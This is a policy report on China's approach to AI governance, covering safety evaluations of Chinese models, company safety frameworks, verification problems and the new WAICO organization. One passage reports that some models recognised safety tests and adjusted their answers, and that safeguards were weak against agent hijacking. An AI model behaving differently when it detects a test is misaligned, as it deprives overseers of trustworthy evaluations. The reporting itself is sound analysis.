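| Attacks on browser software, 41 tasks | Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run any code it chose | The strongest did so in 20 tasks on average |
| Sensitive biology questions | GLM-5.2 answered fewer than other Chinese models | Answered fewer than GLM-5.2 |
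| Repeated attempts to hijack an AI agent | GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models | Closed models held out longer still |

The first two rows measure what a model can do, so the evaluators switched off the American models' outer safeguards. The Chinese models were less dangerous on these tests because they were less capable. The last two rows measure how well safeguards work, with the American ones switched on, and there the Chinese models were less well protected.

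GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten longer tasks in which it acted as an agent to turn a software flaw into an attack. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work either, though the joint test doesn't allow a fair comparison on this point because the American models' safeguards were off. CAISI is part of a government that competes with China, but Britain's participation in the second test makes bias a less likely explanation. Z.ai released a newer model, GLM-5.3, in August.

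There is less evidence on loss of control. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organization, tracks models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers, as *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* explains. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, according to its *AI Safety in China*. Such tests are also becoming harder to trust. Neo Research, a lab in Singapore, placed models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Moonshot's older Kimi K2.6 recognized the test and adjusted its answers in 60 percent of cases, and Zhipu's GLM 5.1 in 39 percent.

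Company policies show a similar gap. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts, including Zeng Yi, graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first. DeepSeek failed, as did the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. None of the three Chinese companies graded had published a full safety framework, although Zhipu had pledged at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to produce one.

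Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta publish frameworks, but all four have weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models approach dangerous limits. No company scored above C- for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the grades rely partly on a survey that Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer. Some low marks may therefore reflect secrecy as much as poor practice.

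### Who would check?

China's official texts contain no method for checking whether countries comply with limits on dangerous AI. The 2023 Initiative calls for AI that people can review and monitor, but does not say whether foreigners could review it. It also asks for "full respect" for differences between countries' policies, and the 2025 Plan makes national sovereignty a guiding principle.

A state can agree by treaty to be inspected, as China has under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But inspectors of AI might need to see unreleased models and training records, which are commercial secrets and which both China and the United States increasingly treat as matters of national security.

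In point 12 of the Plan, China proposes "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", through which countries could accept one another's test results. This fits China's view of sovereignty well, because no foreign inspector would have to enter a Chinese lab. Other countries would still have to trust the tests, though, and China has no clearly independent evaluator whose results it could offer.

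The China AI Safety and Development Association went further in a document it presented in Paris, reproduced by Singer and colleagues. It proposed the UN as the central platform for consultation, with national safety institutes in an active role. It also wanted the international community to keep track of the most advanced systems and be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". Outsiders would need to know a good deal about the AI systems inside each country, but the association did not explain how they would get this information.

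In Shanghai in 2026, several people told Graylin, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and possibly linked to the UN. Speakers at a session on advanced AI suggested shared tests and a common way to report incidents, which would let countries cooperate without adopting the same laws. The precedent was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to avoid collisions. Graylin's Chinese contacts were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its word. None of these proposals settles who could examine an unreleased model or what would happen if a government refused.

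Open-weight models already allow some checking without a treaty. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers, so it needed neither access to Z.ai's offices nor China's consent. The method works only after release, when nobody can recall the copies or press Zhang Jun's "stop button" on all of them. Evaluators also can't use it to see what a company is training or using internally. If China decides to keep its most capable future models in the country, as officials have discussed, foreign evaluators won't be able to test those models this way.

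## How do Western analysts read China's support for the UN, now that it has founded its own AI organization?

WAICO, China's new intergovernmental organization in Shanghai, is independent of the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025 at the conference that published the 2025 Plan, and 29 governments signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. By then China had spent almost three years telling other governments that AI should be governed through the UN. Some Western analysts think WAICO and the appeals to the UN are parts of one plan to spread state control of technology. Others see WAICO mainly as a sales channel, or as a new name for projects that China was already running.

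### What the agreement provides

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes WAICO as an independent organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. According to Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, the treaty's members undertake to make AI available to all, widen cooperation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and deal with AI's risks together. Article 3 limits the organization to civilian AI.

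The same article lists WAICO's tasks. The most concrete is to run a platform that connects members that want AI with members that can provide it. Members will also coordinate their AI strategies, rules and technical standards, support open-source development, and promote "convergence with the process within the U.N. framework".

A Council of member states makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Any state may apply to join, subject to the Council's approval. The Council may also admit outside states and intergovernmental organizations as observers, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a report from a project that follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies.

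Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which sorts countries into ten classes, plus one for the least developed. WAICO can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council agrees and the money does not distort its aims, and it can earn revenue from joint projects. Magliveras notes that the Council still has to work out the details. These will strongly affect how independent the Secretariat is, because China is the host and probably the member best able to pay.

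### How many votes carry a decision?

The Council first tries to reach consensus. If it can't, Article 7 allows two-thirds of the members present and voting to decide, as long as at least two-thirds of all members attend the meeting. The table assumes each member has one vote and nobody abstains.

| Members | Needed for a valid meeting | Votes to decide at the smallest valid meeting | Votes to decide if everyone attends |
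|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras gives lower figures. He writes that 13 votes would be enough with 29 members, and he warns that a single vote could carry a decision with three. Both figures are correct only if someone abstains, since "present and voting" normally leaves out abstentions. If 20 of the 29 members are present and all vote, 13 votes is 65 percent, just short of two-thirds, but 13 is enough if one abstains. If two of the three are present, both must vote in favor unless one abstains, in which case one vote is enough.

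China can't count on votes alone to get the decisions it wants. If all 38 members attend, any 13 could block a proposal, but at the smallest valid meeting, fewer than half the members could pass one. Votes may be rare, because the Council must first exhaust every effort to reach consensus. China will probably have more influence through its money and its role as host than through votes.

The row for three members matters because the treaty takes effect after only three ratifications. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported. Three days later Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said China was the first country to do so. At that point WAICO needed two more ratifications to exist in law, and Guo still spoke of setting it up. Magliveras thinks the low threshold lets the organization start early, but leaves its future in doubt if few other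 signatories ratify.

### Who has joined?

The 29 original signatories were 13 Asian countries, 10 African countries, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela, Belarus and Serbia. Representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC also lists Tanzania, Dominica and Georgia among the countries that joined later, bringing membership to 37 in August. Guo put the number at 38 in November.

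SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's land and population, though China alone accounts for more than a third of those people. No member of the European Union or NATO is on the August list. Singapore and Saudi Arabia, early backers of the 2024 resolution, are also absent, as are India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates. Those last three belong to BRICS, the group of large emerging economies, so it is hard to treat WAICO as simply an arm of that group.

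The 2024 resolution had more than three times as many co-sponsors as WAICO has signatories, but co-sponsoring a recommendation is much easier than joining a body that charges dues.

Two months before the signing, Arindrajit Basu of Leiden University wrote that developing countries had neither explicitly endorsed China's diplomatic push on AI nor backed the institutions it proposed (*China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026). That judgment is now partly out of date, because dozens of them have backed one of those institutions by signing. But a signature commits a government to little until it ratifies, and after ratifying it can leave with a year's notice.

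Basu's broader prediction has held up better. He expected developing countries to take what they found useful from China, the European Union and the United States without adopting any one power's view of technology. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia have joined WAICO and also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which is tied to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies.

### Is China trying to spread state control?

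Basu thinks they may be helping China more than they intend. He argues that China at first spread its influence over technology mainly by exporting it, including 5G networks and facial recognition systems, and is now also campaigning to change the rules through the UN and smaller bodies. He expects China to use WAICO to build agreement among friendly governments and then coordinate their positions at the UN. On this reading, China's support for the UN is real but self-interested, because the UN gives governments the leading voice and China wants governments in control.

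The prediction about coordination is plausible. Thirty-eight states would be a useful bloc in a General Assembly of 193, though far from a majority. China and Zambia already lead a larger and looser Group of Friends on AI capacity-building, which by Basu's count brings together eighty countries and UN entities.

Basu's evidence from the UN is weaker. He writes that the 2024 resolution connects AI with sustainable development and "national sovereignty", but its English text does not contain the word "sovereignty". The word appears in the 2023 Initiative and the 2025 Plan, which China did not have to negotiate. He also asserts that China increasingly believes it can control the UN, but the resolution's language on human rights suggests that other governments can still make China compromise at the UN.

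His comparison with the internet also doesn't show that Chinese diplomacy changes what governments do. He points out that Iran, Russia, India and Indonesia all block online content or shut down networks, but mainly for domestic reasons. A government that already wants such controls may welcome China's support without needing to be persuaded.

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, argues that China favors the parts of the UN system in which states negotiate with one another. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments published by CEIAS, a Slovak think tank on Asia, he says China embraces the intergovernmental elements of the Global Digital Compact but is cooler towards the Internet Governance Forum, where companies and civil society take part. The forum is also a UN creation, so China's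 preference for talks among governments can explain the difference, while a preference for the UN can't.

Caster thinks WAICO could train officials, set standards and build networks until China's approach looks normal, and that members could then promote that approach elsewhere. He doesn't expect WAICO to replace existing bodies. He is especially worried that Serbia, a European state, has given the organization early legitimacy. But WAICO had not yet trained anyone or set a standard when he wrote, so his argument rests on China's record in internet governance. He calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" for now.

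### A market for Chinese technology

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China also sees WAICO as a rival to Western-led bodies, but puts more weight on what China could sell. In DigiChina's forum on the Shanghai conference, she describes WAICO as a way to move developing countries onto China's AI "stack", the chips, cloud services, models and applications on which an AI system runs. The treaty's matching platform supports her reading, because most members have limited technology of their own, as SESEC notes, and Chinese companies would be the obvious suppliers.

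Schaefer says China's earlier attempts to found technology governance organizations have not been particularly successful, although she finds this offer more attractive than most. She wanted a broader range of countries to sign before she would believe WAICO was gaining traction. WAICO had nine more members by November, but the eight named in the August list are much like the original signatories.

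Dependence on Chinese technology is also less certain when the models are open. In the CEIAS collection, Alicia García Herrero, chief economist for Asia Pacific at the bank Natixis, points out that free access makes such models attractive but also makes it hard for their developers to charge much. She therefore thinks China could lead in capability and still fail to build profitable AI companies. Openness weakens political control too. Basu fears that Chinese models will censor topics such as the right to protest wherever people use them, but a user with enough skill and computing power can retrain an open model. Many WAICO members have little of either and may rely on Chinese firms to install and update their systems, so dependence is more likely to come from those services than from the model itself.

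Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, doubts that analysts should treat WAICO mainly as a body that sets norms. She sees it mostly as a way to bring together AI work that China was already doing with individual countries. For example, China set up an AI center for the BRICS countries in Shanghai in January 2025, and Basu mentions another with Laos. At the 2026 conference, Xi promised more regional centers, an AI weather-warning system, and 5,000 places on training courses and seminars for developing countries.

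Blablová expects WAICO to give China more partners and a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN, so she doesn't conclude that it is harmless to Western interests. Norms might then spread as countries install Chinese models and infrastructure, and WAICO would have little need to write any. She adds that users in many countries would be safer if WAICO encouraged more rigorous testing of Chinese models.

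Her reading fits the evidence best so far, because training courses and regional centers existed before the treaty, whereas a common WAICO position at the UN, or a WAICO standard, was still only possible. In *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, a Jamestown Foundation article, Thome (2026) sees WAICO as a sign of China's growing confidence in offering the world a non-Western order. She too acknowledges that little is known about the organization.

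### Why would a government join?

Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, thinks policymakers in Washington tend to dismiss Chinese promises of equality and respect for other cultures because the promises are not aimed at them. Most countries have no leading AI laboratory and could be shut out of an economy built on AI. An offer to prevent this matters to their leaders, whatever China's motives.

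Costigan also sees limits to the promise. China is finding it harder to pass as a developing country, and she doubts that it would honor diversity where its own political interests were at stake. She gives the example of Taiwan, which is developing a language model with local government data, minority languages and traditional Chinese characters to depend less on China. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that effort.

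The choice of signatories suggests that many governments saw WAICO as an economic matter. Kazakhstan sent its minister for AI and digital development, and Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs. Brunei and Togo sent the ministers responsible for communications and digital transformation. But Laos and Pakistan sent their foreign ministers, so diplomatic ties to China probably also mattered. In October, China added another practical reason to join by promising members easier access under its draft export controls.

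Recent American policy may have helped China. Blablová calls that policy "confusing and rapidly changing", and mentions the brief period when foreigners needed export licenses to use Anthropic's models. She thinks China might look like the steadier partner. China's draft controls, which came two months after she wrote, weaken that comparison.

### Does WAICO complement the UN?

China presents WAICO as consistent with its support for the UN. At a press conference in June 2026, reported by CGTN (2026), the government described the plan for the organization as multilateralism in practice and a response to the Global South's call to close the digital divide. According to SESEC's summary, one of WAICO's three priorities is to help the UN play a better role, partly by carrying out the Global Digital Compact. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and gave an opening address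 at the conference the next day. His presence gave WAICO some standing but did not make it a UN body or give it a UN mandate.

China's claim is convincing on capacity-building. The 2024 resolution provided no new money, and an organization that pays for training would fill part of that gap, even if not every state joined.

In its 2023 Initiative, China supported UN talks about an international institution for AI, but it later proposed and founded WAICO in Shanghai. WAICO's 38 signatories are fewer than a fifth of the UN's members, so a rule-making role for WAICO is hard to reconcile with China's objection to small groups that make rules for everyone. WAICO's openness to new members partly resolves this conflict, but by China's own principle it can write rules only for the states that join.

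The UN has left room for such a body. The Global Dialogue, which the General Assembly set up alongside the Scientific Panel in resolution 79/325, held its first session in July 2026, the month WAICO was founded. Neither the Dialogue nor the Panel makes rules, and Magliveras points out that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. He asks how the Dialogue could leave WAICO out if WAICO produced binding rules, but producing them is not among the functions he lists for it. WAICO is more likely to influence the UN through positions its members agree on beforehand, as Basu and Blablová expect.

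### The American position

The United States backed UN resolutions on AI in 2024, including China's, but its policy changed under President Donald Trump. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI.

Basu describes a wider American retreat. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance treated safety concerns as a hindrance in a race America had to win. A year later in New Delhi, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said the administration wanted the world to use American AI "from the bottom up", starting with the chips. The administration's AI Action Plan mentions diplomacy mainly as a way to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Early in 2026 the United States also left the Freedom Online Coalition, which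 promotes human rights online, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build technical skills.

Krishnan's aim is close to the one Schaefer attributes to China. Both governments want other countries to build on their technology, and the main difference is that China also offers those countries seats in an organization. Wanting to sell technology abroad therefore hardly distinguishes China, though this doesn't make its motives generous.

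American withdrawal also makes China's support for the UN harder to interpret. China gains goodwill by defending institutions that the United States criticizes, and it risks little because neither of the new UN bodies can bind it. A Chinese proposal to limit what the country's developers may build, or to let outsiders inspect them, would be much stronger evidence of its commitment.

If such limits do emerge, they may not start at the UN. In July 2026, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group wrote for DigiChina that an AI dialogue between the United States and China was "still taking shape", and that safety might be one of the few areas where their interests were beginning to overlap. China can hold such talks and still support the UN, but its willingness to hold them suggests that in practice it, too, sees a place for agreements between the countries that build the most advanced systems.
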